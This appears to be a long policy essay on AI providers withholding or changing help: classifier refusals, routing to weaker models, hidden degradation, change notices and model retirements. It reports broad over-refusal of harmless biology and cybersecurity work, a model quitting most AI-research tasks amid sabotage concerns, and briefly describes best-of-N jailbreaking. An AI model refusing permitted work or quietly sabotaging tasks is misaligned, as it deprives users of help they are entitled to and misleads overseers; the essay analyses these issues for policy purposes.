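Even with visible safeguards, independent testers had trouble measuring how good Fable 5 was. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how they had to choose between testing Fable 5 alone and testing the mixture of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and refusals that customers received. They could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly, so nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could check how the underlying model performed on the subjects that the classifiers blocked.

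How refusals were scored made a large difference in those subjects. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, scored Fable 5 both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. It got 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a biologist would have learned almost nothing from the index about how well Fable 5 would serve them.

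Artificial Analysis, which had tested Fable 5 before launch, published only a blended score, with Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks. The score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first, but it does not measure the performance of any single model.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Claude Code sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through one. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the tasks, because the classifiers did not select them at random.

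The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. This rule was for monitoring and did not limit answers, but it too left customers with less independent evidence.

Still, these evaluators could see when they were no longer getting answers from Fable 5. If Anthropic had kept its hidden limit, a test of AI engineering would have mixed full-strength and weakened answers, and no log would have shown which were which. A low score could have reflected either the model's own ability or Anthropic's limit.

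### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

The safeguards have since become less crude. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology filters to reduce false positives substantially, and it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through two expanded verification programmes. In most Claude apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic has also relaxed the 30-day rule for some business customers, who can keep using the model without data retention until a system for monitoring data on their own infrastructure is ready.

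It is less clear how Fable 5.2 handles AI research. Anthropic advertises it as well suited to machine-learning experiments, but the verification programmes do not cover frontier development. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) refers to a limit that Anthropic disclosed in November and cites the company's system card, which reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Anthropic denies that it trains Claude to sabotage work.

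The figure is consistent with the denial. A model might stop early because it predicts that it cannot succeed, because its training rewarded short attempts, or because its developer trained it to avoid that kind of work. The user sees the same unfinished job in each case. This is harder for a regulator than the June case, because there may be no separate filter to inspect or flagged request to find in a log.

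*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. Classifiers still screen the model, but they send requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5's classifiers did. Leaving out those tasks may therefore have let Anthropic interrupt harmless work less often.

### Four ways to withhold help

A neutrality rule that banned all limits on lawful requests would remove useful safeguards, and one that allowed anything a provider called safety would allow what Anthropic did in June. It would work better to treat four practices separately:

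| Practice | Example | Can the user tell? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The API blocks a request to Fable 5 and gives a category of reason | Yes | Allow for a genuine safety reason |
| Visible routing | The Claude app sends a request to Opus 4.8 with a notice | Yes, if the notice reaches whoever relies on the answer | Allow on the same terms |
| Hidden degradation | Fable 5's original limit on frontier development | Rarely | Ban |
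| Ability never trained in | Cybersecurity tasks left out of Opus 5's training | The weakness may show, but the reason doesn't | Allow, with disclosure |

Open refusal interferes least with a customer's ability to go elsewhere. A biologist whose request Fable 5 refuses knows at once that she needs another model. But Fable 5's restrictions were broad. Anthropic said that it had sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. A regulator could accept such broad restrictions for a few months after launch if the company then narrowed the filter, as Anthropic did. They would be harder to accept permanently, because most biology is harmless.

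Users are usually better off with visible routing than with no answer. But a notice in a chat window doesn't help a company whose software calls the model thousands of times a night. Those customers need a machine-readable notice in the response itself. Anthropic provides one when API customers opt in to its automatic fallback, but in Claude Code it put the notice where even professional testers had to search for it. If the substitute model is cheaper, the customer should also pay the lower price.

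Hidden degradation takes away the customer's chance to complain or switch providers. Users who know that some answers are deliberately bad also can't be sure about the rest. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single poor answer doesn't prove sabotage. If sabotage lowered a model's success rate from 60% to 50%, a tester would need roughly 400 attempts with each version to have a good chance of noticing, and an ordinary user has no untouched version to compare with.

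The best argument for hiding a limit is that visible limits teach people how to evade them. But an AI company can refuse a request openly without revealing which words triggered the refusal, just as banks can decline to explain some account closures without falsifying a suspect's balance to mislead them. Anthropic's choices also weaken the argument, since it used visible safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where evasion could do more immediate harm. A hidden limit might be defensible in a specific emergency, with a regulator's approval and an end date.

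An ability that a developer never trained into its model most resembles a service that a carrier never offered, which customers generally can't demand. A duty to train a model in every lawful skill would be expensive and sometimes reckless, and would raise the First Amendment problem in its strongest form. But leaving an ability out of training withholds it from legitimate users along with everyone else. Anthropic can lift Mythos's filters for a hospital's security team, but it can't make the same exception for an ability that Opus 5 was never trained in.

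Withheld training can also hide discrimination. A developer might keep a model that is good at AI research for its own staff and sell a version that is not. Every customer would get the same product, so the developer would not violate a rule that only required equal treatment among customers. A provider should therefore disclose which abilities it has deliberately held back and whether it uses a stronger version itself. The disclosure would also have to cover training a model to give up on certain work, which is hidden degradation even though it happens before release, and which outsiders can easily mistake for a missing skill.

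### Equal treatment does not produce neutral answers

Even if an assistant gave every user the same help with every lawful request, its answers would not be neutral. Suppose a thousand people ask whether their city should adopt rent control. The assistant has to give an opinion or withhold one, choose which evidence to put first, and decide how much space to give to economists' objections and to tenants who might otherwise have to move. It would treat all thousand people equally even if every answer favored the same side.

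A model will always have some default balance of views, because its training text contains more of some views than others. Post-training and the system prompt can shift that balance. A developer who decides not to interfere keeps the balance of the training text, which isn't neutral either.

Developers can reduce bias, and Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness. But someone has to define a fair answer before anyone can test for one. Equal effort is a reasonable standard when a student asks for the best case on each side of a tax debate, but giving both sides equal weight would mislead people who ask whether vaccines cause autism. Matching answers to each user's opinions would not help, since the assistant would then flatter everybody.

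Some writers would instead regulate the choices around an answer. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, proposes "assistant neutrality", a narrow set of duties on transparency and user choice. In September 2025, the court in *United States v. Google* barred Google from making exclusive default contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. She argues that the court left a gap because it did not address how assistants build their answers or whether users can see the sources.

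Srinivasan argues that power over users comes from two places. Whoever controls the button or wake word on a phone decides which assistant answers first. The assistant then determines which sources to use and whether to show them, and could quietly favour its owner's products. Srinivasan would ban exclusive control of the button and let users easily reassign it. Assistants would have to disclose what they relied on, with links where feasible. Competitors could buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair terms, and an independent body would publish figures such as the share of answers that cite sources. She thinks the Federal Trade Commission could act under its existing power over unfair methods of competition.

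She presents the plan as the least restrictive option because it would not regulate how anyone ranks results or designs a page. That is convincing for the button, since a regulator can check, without reading any answers, whether a user can change a setting.

Source disclosure is harder to keep separate from content. An assistant that has searched the web can list the pages it opened, but an answer that comes from the model's weights has no such list, because training blends the influence of a vast number of documents. A link the model adds afterwards may have had nothing to do with the answer. If a regulator publishes how often answers name a source, companies can improve their figures by attaching weak sources. The regulator would then want to judge the quality of the sources, which on a disputed subject means judging the answer.

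The federal government has already gone further than that as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that models must not favour. Another president could keep the word "neutrality" and name a different dogma. The order applies to purchasing, where the government has more freedom than it has as a regulator, but a general law against biased answers would have officials decide what counts as neutral for the whole public.

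A rule on self-interest would avoid most of this. It could require the provider to tell the user when an assistant recommends a laptop because the manufacturer paid for the recommendation or because the assistant's owner makes the laptop. The regulator would need to check contracts and ownership records, but would not have to judge the laptops themselves.

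## Notice before a model's behaviour changes

Equal treatment does not protect customers from a provider that changes the service for all of them overnight. Under a duty to give notice, the provider could still make the change but would have to tell customers first. Telephone companies, banks and online platforms already owe such duties. AI companies usually promise notice before they withdraw a model, but seldom before they change how one behaves.

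### Notice rules already in use

The statute requires 120 days' notice of a change in telephone charges, but in practice the period is shorter. Congress raised it from 30 days to 90 in 1976 and to 120 in 1990, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, but also let the FCC shorten it. Local telephone companies can use a faster procedure that requires 15 days' notice of an increase and 7 of a reduction. The FCC's *July 1, 2026 Annual Access Charge Tariff Filings* (2026) required companies that wanted higher rates from 1 July to file them on 16 June, and gave objectors until 23 June to ask the FCC to suspend or reject them. If the FCC does nothing in that time, the law treats the new rate as lawful. Otherwise, the FCC can suspend the rate for up to five months and hold a hearing, where the carrier has to prove that the rate is reasonable.

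Even this procedure may come to apply to fewer charges, because the FCC's *Reforming Legacy Rules for an All-IP Future, Accelerating Network Modernization* (2026) proposes to end tariffs for many of the charges that still have them.

A separate rule on network changes is closer to what AI customers need, because it concerns how the service works. *Notice of network changes*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires established local telephone companies to give public notice of a change that will affect a competitor's ability to provide service, the connections between networks, or how customers' equipment attaches to the line. According to FindLaw, a legal website, companies must usually give at least 12 months' notice, or six months if they can make the change sooner.

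In March 2026 the FCC decided that companies no longer had to file these notices with it. It had processed more than 400 of them in two years and received no comments opposing any. But it refused to drop the requirement for public notice, because an unannounced change could disrupt service for other companies' customers (Federal Register, 2026). A notice on the company's website is enough if anyone can read it for free. The FCC's rules on network changes don't currently require notice to ordinary subscribers, though carriers give it in practice.

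Payment and consumer rules do protect ordinary customers, and several of them give the customer a way out as well as a warning:

| Rule | Notice period | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone tariffs | 15 days for an increase and 7 for a reduction under the fast procedure; otherwise up to 120 | A change to a published charge or practice | In force, but the FCC has proposed ending many tariffs |
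| US network changes | Usually 12 or 6 months; 10 days for faster changes and 90 for retiring copper lines under the 2026 revision | An effect on competitors' service, connections or customers' equipment | In force; the FCC left the start date of the revised periods open |
| US electronic payments (Regulation E) | 21 days | Higher fees, more liability, fewer kinds of transfer or tighter limits | In force |
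| US credit cards (Regulation Z) | 45 days | Significant changes, such as a higher interest rate or fee | In force |
| EU payment contracts | Two months | A change to the contract, with exceptions for some interest and exchange rates | In force until a replacement agreed in November 2025 takes effect |
| EU platform-to-business rule | At least 15 days, and longer if businesses need time to adapt | A change to the platform's terms | The European Commission proposed repeal in November 2025 |
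| EU Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | "Reasonably in advance" | A change that harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way | In force |

Most of these rules don't apply to an AI model's behaviour. The platform-to-business rule covers services such as marketplaces and app stores that connect businesses with consumers, so it probably doesn't cover a developer who only buys API access.

Article 19 applies to EU consumers who subscribe to an assistant, and to some who pay with personal data instead of money. A provider may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra and the provider explains the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way, the consumer can end the contract without charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.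 The consumer loses this right if the provider lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost, which gives providers a reason to offer that option.

### What AI companies announce

A developer who calls a snapshot needs no notice of changes to the weights, because they stay fixed until the model retires. Aliases are riskier because the model behind them can change. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it retires chat variants such as `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, but it makes no such promise about updates to the model behind a `chat-latest` name. It reports those updates in its changelog when they happen.

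The layers around the weights can change with even less warning. In spring 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that between late February and early March, Claude had gone from reading several files before changing anything to editing first. She called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of her data because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning.

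Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how long Claude reasons before it answers, from high to medium. On high, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn, and Claude kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
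- On 16 April, it added a length limit to the system prompt, telling Claude to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the limit on 20 April after finding that it had hurt the quality of Claude's code.

The API was unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded in *24th April 2026* that the complaints had a real basis but that the models were not the cause. A rule against changing the weights would therefore not have helped these customers.

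The three changes may not fully explain the decline Laurenzo measured, since it began in late February. In early February, Anthropic had begun letting Claude decide how much to reason on each task, which may account for some of the decline.

Many users told Anthropic that it had not highlighted the change to a lower effort setting. Cherny answered that a pop-up in Claude Code had flagged it, and a spokesperson pointed to the changelog. Anthropic seems to have told people when the change took effect, which left them no time to prepare. According to Nolan, Claude Code users could raise the effort themselves, but in mid-April people on the Pro version of Cowork, a sister product that the changes also affected, could not.

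Notice alone had a limited effect even when users could act on it. Anthropic added start-up messages and made the effort control more visible, but most people still left effort on medium. Some may have preferred the faster answers. Others probably did not connect the mistakes they saw with a setting they had never chosen.

The same uncertainty would affect a claim under Article 19. A hobbyist in France who used Claude Code could have restored high effort without paying more, so Anthropic could argue that the hobbyist had no right to leave. A Cowork subscriber had a better claim, but would have had to show that the harm was more than minor, and Anthropic had found in its own tests that the model was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort.

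After the investigation, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations. It also promised a trial period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make Claude less capable. These are sensible engineering measures, but none gives customers advance notice. Anthropic also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than two months later, it released Fable 5 with a hidden limit designed to weaken some answers. The April statement addressed complaints about falling quality, not safety limits, but customers could reasonably have read it as covering both, and they had no way to enforce it.

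Users get the least warning about changes to safety classifiers. These can change even when the model snapshot is fixed, and a biologist might learn that a filter has been tightened only when a request is first refused.

### The 30-day data rule for Fable 5

A provider can also change its data-handling terms without changing the model's answers. Some businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or Claude's answers. From 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic required 30 days' storage for that model and others in its class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule also applies when the models run on other companies' cloud platforms. Consumers saw no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

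Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. Software that checks each request and immediately discards it may miss the pattern.

The rule covered only the new models, so a bank that could not accept it could stay on an older version of Claude under its existing terms. AWS's *Data retention* confirms this for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. If a request conflicts with a customer's own retention setting, Amazon blocks it and returns an error, so these customers cannot accept the new rule by accident. This is better than Anthropic's approach to the effort setting, which changed for customers who did nothing.

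Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule difficult because they wanted the new model but couldn't let Anthropic hold their data. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system, developed with more than 100 of them, that can store the data in the customer's own cloud account. The customer's staff, instead of Anthropic's, can review anything the monitoring software flags.

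In the meantime, eligible customers are exempt from the rule, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* reserves the right to modify or withdraw the exemption and mentions no notice period. A hospital whose product relies on the exemption could lose that exemption at short notice unless its contract provides more protection. Customers can also stay on an older model only until Anthropic retires it.

### Why a "material" change is hard to define

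A notice rule needs a trigger. A bank can easily tell whether it is raising a fee, but a developer will find it much harder to tell whether an update has made a model worse, because people use the model for thousands of purposes and the update can help with some and harm others.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it will affect users. The April length limit added two sentences to the prompt and had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. But a company that uses Claude to sort invoices might not notice if Anthropic replaced all the model's weights.

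Customers can also disagree about whether a change is good. Medium effort was significantly faster on most tasks and used up customers' allowances more slowly. A programmer renaming variables was probably better off with it, while one redesigning a database was worse off.

Average scores hide this. Suppose that a provider tests two versions of a model on the same cases, and that accuracy rises from 80% to 88%:

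| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| Old version wrong | 13% | 7% | 20% |
| Total | 88% | 12% | 100% |

The new version fixes 13% of all cases and breaks 5%, for a net gain of 8 percentage points. The 5% is the **negative flip rate**, the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues used the measure for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021).

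A customer with 10,000 requests a day would get 800 more correct answers from the new version, but 500 requests that used to work would fail. Those new failures could do more harm than the ones the update fixes. The customer may have learned where the old version was weak and had a person check those cases, but nobody would be checking the cases that had always worked.

Developers can reduce negative flips. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on that made an updated language model more consistent with its predecessor. It cut negative flips by up to 40%, for instance in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. Regressions therefore depend partly on how much effort developers choose to put into compatibility, and a provider that had to publish its flip rate would have more reason to make that effort.

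The flip rate needs careful measurement, though, because a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. Suppose the old version always gets 66% of cases right, always gets 14% wrong, and is right 70% of the time on the remaining 20%, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If the provider runs this version twice, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one on the uncertain cases is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, which is 4.2% of all cases, even though the model hasn't changed. A reported flip rate of 5% could then be mostly ordinary variation. The provider should also measure the flip rate between two runs of the old version and publish both figures.

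The choice of test matters just as much. In the best-known early study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

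Critics pointed out that the first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "prime". The drop in working code was also a weak sign of lower ability, because a person could delete the marks. But the marks would have broken a product that ran the code automatically. Those models are long out of date, and the figures don't apply to current ones. The study is still a useful warning that a change can be trivial to one customer and serious to another, and that a single test can make drift look larger or smaller than it is.

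Claude Code's more recent troubles suggest that a provider may struggle to detect a regression in its own product. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The changes had reached different customers at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause. A rule that required notice only of changes the provider knew to be harmful would not have covered most of these problems.

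### What a useful notice would contain

Telephone law offers a template for such notices. FindLaw's *Notice of network changes* lists what a company's notice must include: a contact, the date and place of the change, a technical description and the "reasonably foreseeable impact". The last item matters because it makes the company consider the effects on others without requiring it to predict every failure.

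An AI notice could follow the same pattern, with three main parts. In the first, the provider would describe what was changing, such as the weights, system prompt, default effort, classifier or data terms, and list the affected products and dates. "Improved performance" would be too vague. For a classifier change, the provider could give the subject area and the expected change in refusals without revealing what triggers a block.

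The provider would then publish test results for both versions, broken down by type of task. These should include the negative flip rate, refusal rate, speed and typical cost per task. The provider should use the same core tests for every notice and explain any substitution, because it would otherwise be tempted to pick tests that flatter the new version.

Published results can't cover every use, so business customers should also be able to try the new version during the notice period. Small customers may still miss a problem. If an update breaks 5% of cases, a developer who checks only 20 has about a 36% chance of seeing no failures, so the provider's larger tests would still be needed.

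Finally, the notice would tell customers how to stay on the old version and for how long. This is the most valuable part, but the resources it requires vary greatly. Keeping high effort as an option requires little beyond the computing the provider was already supplying. Keeping two sets of weights running takes scarce capacity, so the period would have to be shorter. When a default setting changes, the provider should keep existing customers on the old setting until they choose otherwise, since most Claude Code users stayed on whatever effort level Anthropic had picked.

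### Small changes happen constantly

AI companies could object that they change something almost every day. If every change required formal notice, customers would stop reading the notices, and engineers might put off small repairs to avoid the paperwork. For example, OpenAI should not have had to wait two weeks to speed up GPT-5.2.

The objection holds against advance notice for every change, but it is much weaker against a dated public log. Engineers already record what they release, so publishing a short entry would take little extra work. Customers could ignore the log until something went wrong and then look for changes around that date. Because companies often release changes gradually, the log should also let customers see which version their own account had on a given day.

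Advance notice could be limited to four kinds of change:

1. An alias starts pointing to different weights.
2. The provider changes a default that affects quality, such as the effort level.
3. A change to the prompt, classifiers or surrounding software raises negative flips or refusals on the core tests by more than a set amount, after allowing for ordinary variation.
4. The provider stores more customer data or uses it for a new purpose.

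The set amount might start at 2% of cases. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and a provider could stay below it by splitting a large change into several small ones. Measuring each update against the version in use at the last formal notice would stop providers from avoiding notice this way.

Fifteen days' notice seems a reasonable minimum for businesses. It matches the period for telephone rate increases and the EU's platform rule, and it gives most developers time to run their tests. The two months required by EU payment law would be hard to justify for a product that improves as fast as an AI model. Urgent safety fixes would need an exception, perhaps like the one in the FCC's network rules for events outside a company's control, which requires notice as soon as practicable and an explanation for the short notice.

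This rule would have required advance notice of only one of the three changes to Claude Code. Anthropic would have had to announce the lower effort level by 17 February to introduce it on 4 March, but could still have offered medium effort immediately to anyone troubled by frozen screens. Because the length limit had passed Anthropic's tests, the company would only have had to record it in the log, then add a correction when the broader evaluations found the 3% drop.

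Nobody at Anthropic knew about the memory bug, so no notice could have described it. But users would have learned from a log entry for 26 March that Anthropic had just changed how Claude retained its reasoning in idle sessions. Programmers who noticed Claude becoming forgetful that week would have had a good idea of where to look for the cause.

The FCC's experience suggests that a regulator doesn't need to receive every notice. Companies filed hundreds of notices that nobody opposed, and the agency kept the part that was useful to the people affected. AI providers could likewise publish notices in a standard format that customers' software can read. A regulator would then need to step in only when a customer showed that a provider had left out a change or misreported its tests.

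## Retiring a model its users depend on

Customers who get notice of an update can test the new version and adapt to it, but when a model is retired, they may have nothing equivalent to move to, even with notice. When a telephone company asks for permission under section 214 of the Communications Act to end a service, the FCC considers what the company's customers could use instead. AI companies decide for themselves when to retire a model and what counts as a replacement.

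### How a telephone company ends a service

The FCC lets most applications through without a formal decision, even though the law sounds strict. The carrier must notify its customers by letter no later than the day it applies. The letter explains that the FCC will normally agree unless customers couldn't get the service or "a reasonable substitute" from another carrier. The Federal Register (2016) sets out the same standard. The FCC then publishes the application, and anyone affected has 15 days to object. The carrier has permission on the 31st day unless FCC staff have held the application for closer review.

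In a closer review, the staff weigh the carrier's cost of continuing the service, how much people need the service in general, how much they need these particular facilities, whether alternatives would cost more, and whether adequate alternatives exist. Such reviews are rare. According to the FCC's 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the largest carriers have filed about 12 applications a year since 2013, and only about a tenth drew objections. The staff pulled three for closer review and later approved them all.

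The FCC tried a more demanding test when companies began to replace copper telephone lines with internet-based and wireless service. Under the adequate-replacement test, which the FCC (2016) wrote for carriers that wanted automatic approval, the new service had to meet three conditions:

1. It offered substantially similar network performance and service quality.
2. It met the rules on emergency calls and on access for disabled people, and protected customers about as well against security risks.
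3. It worked with key applications, such as burglar alarms and medical monitors.

Hardly anyone used the test. The FCC received the first application nearly eight years after adopting the test, and AT&T had to spend several months on performance testing before it could file. Carriers used a simpler alternative from 2018 only eight times in almost seven years.

In March 2025, FCC staff let carriers grandfather old services (close them to new customers but keep serving existing ones) without applying. The FCC proposed making this change permanent that July and did so in March 2026. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) also replaced both tests with a list of five acceptable substitutes, including internet-based calling and mobile service. A carrier need only certify that at least one is available at every location it is leaving. The order also cuts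 the largest carriers' wait from 60 days to the 31 that apply to everyone else, and overrides state rules that would keep the old networks running.

The FCC indefinitely delayed the order's central provisions while it dealt with their paperwork requirements, and it took comments on those requirements until 13 July, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Calls for Input on Streamlining Network Improvement Paperwork* (2026). The rest of the order took effect in May.

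The FCC's main argument was cost. When the FCC adopted the order, Carr (2026) pointed out in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that one company reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. The company had an interest in reporting a high figure, but the problem is real. A network costs almost as much to maintain for a thousand households as for ten thousand, so the cost per customer rises as customers leave, and the same is true of old AI models.

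### Gas pipelines and power plants

Gas companies face a stricter rule under section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act. They can't abandon a pipeline or a service until federal regulators have held a hearing and found either that the gas is running out or that the public interest permits the closure. The duty can outlast the contract that created it. In *California v. Southland Royalty* (1978), landowners regained the rights to their gas when a 50-year lease expired, and wanted to sell it in a more profitable market. The Supreme Court held that they needed regulators' permission first, because the gas was already going to interstate customers. A similar rule for AI could require a provider to keep offering any model it had ever sold to the public, even after every customer's contract had ended.

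Power plants offer a more useful precedent. An owner can usually close a plant after giving notice, but the grid operator may arrange to pay for a delay. Talen Energy planned to close its Brandon Shores and H.A. Wagner plants near Baltimore in 2025. PJM, which runs the regional grid, found that the area's supply would be unreliable if the plants closed before new transmission lines were ready. Under a settlement that federal regulators approved in May 2025, Talen receives about $180 million a year to keep them available until 2029. Electricity customers, mostly in the Baltimore area, pay for this.

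Talen doesn't have to bear the cost of a delay that benefits other people, and the payments are meant to last only until the replacement is ready. An AI rule could copy both features. The finding that justified the payments would be harder to reproduce. Engineers can calculate whether a city will have enough power without a plant, but there is no agreed method for deciding when users can manage without a model.

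### GPT-4o's two retirements

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 model. In response to loud complaints from users, Altman said on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back. Altman added that if OpenAI ever retired the model, "we will give plenty of notice", as Willison recorded at the time.

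On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until 3 April, but only inside custom GPTs, the assistants that customers configure for themselves. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had a better personality and more support for creative work, and that users could now adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. The second was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

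If 200 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 200,000 people. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so if the percentage was of all users, the share was higher among those who could choose GPT-4o.

Low use is also weak evidence that a replacement is adequate. When the consumer group Public Knowledge objected that mobile service was not a suitable substitute for a wired line, the FCC made a similar argument, answering that about 76% of adults already lived in homes with only mobile phones. But the people who would lose something were those who had kept their wired lines, and the majority's choice is little evidence that mobile service would suit them. Likewise, most ChatGPT users had moved to the new default, but those who chose GPT-4o from the menu every day had presumably tried its successors and preferred the old model.

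Developers heard much earlier. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI gave API customers 91 days' notice that it would shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API model that tracked the version in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had not yet announced a date for removing the model from ChatGPT.

Developers could not preserve the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of it, and that the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o is from November 2024. OpenAI recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` as the substitute, then shut that down on 23 July. A developer who switched to it on the last day the old model was available had to switch again five months later.

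### What studies of the users found

Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 of them gave a reason for keeping the model. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37% of these, and GPT-4o's style or the quality of its responses in 31%. Another 28% said that no alternative was equivalent. (A post could give two reasons.)

In about 46% of the posts that made demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access restored or maintained. About 12% included requests for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better substitute. Only 3.5% included requests for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, and about 1% for compensation or another specific remedy.

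These figures describe a campaign, not ChatGPT's users as a whole. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which wrote nearly ten each on average, and people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into categories and has so far published only preliminary checks of the sorting, so the broad pattern is probably reliable but small differences between categories aren't.

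Smaller studies show more clearly what people had lost. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user says of a companion named Rui that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another compares using the new model to meeting a new person. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that some members had transferred a companion's personality to a new model while others had tried and failed. Members also complained that personalities drifted when the model had supposedly not changed, so keeping a model available under the same name would not have satisfied all of them. Some complaints were practical. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a user who thought the new model reasoned worse and contradicted itself.

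The broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), compiled 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, including GPT-4o's removal and the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. For 19 of the cases, it analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. It used software to detect signs of distress in the language, and compared the results with three unrelated communities to allow for wider trends. On average, signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately after the disruptions, and so did the emotional intensity of language associated with grief.

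Reactions were worse when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, and when the company gave them no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. In 22 of the 30 cases companies gave no such help, and in 20 they didn't explain the change adequately beforehand. Poor communication isn't among the main predictors of a worse reaction listed by Do and colleagues, but they cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning made people feel less loss when an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. So notice probably helps, but practical help might be more useful, and a duty that required only notice would leave it out.

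The study can't show how many people were harmed, because it measures what communities wrote, and upset people are more likely to post after a shutdown. The software can also misclassify a figure of speech as a sign of suicidal thinking. Still, the result is strong enough to justify some precautions, particularly cheap ones.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which examined five Reddit communities, reported that no major platform had deliberately designed how a companion chatbot should end. It recommends a clear ending, because users find it harder to adjust when they can't tell whether a companion has gone for good. By that standard, OpenAI handled its first retirement of GPT-4o especially badly. Users lost the model, got it back within days, and then spent almost six months not knowing how long it would last.

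### What the providers promise

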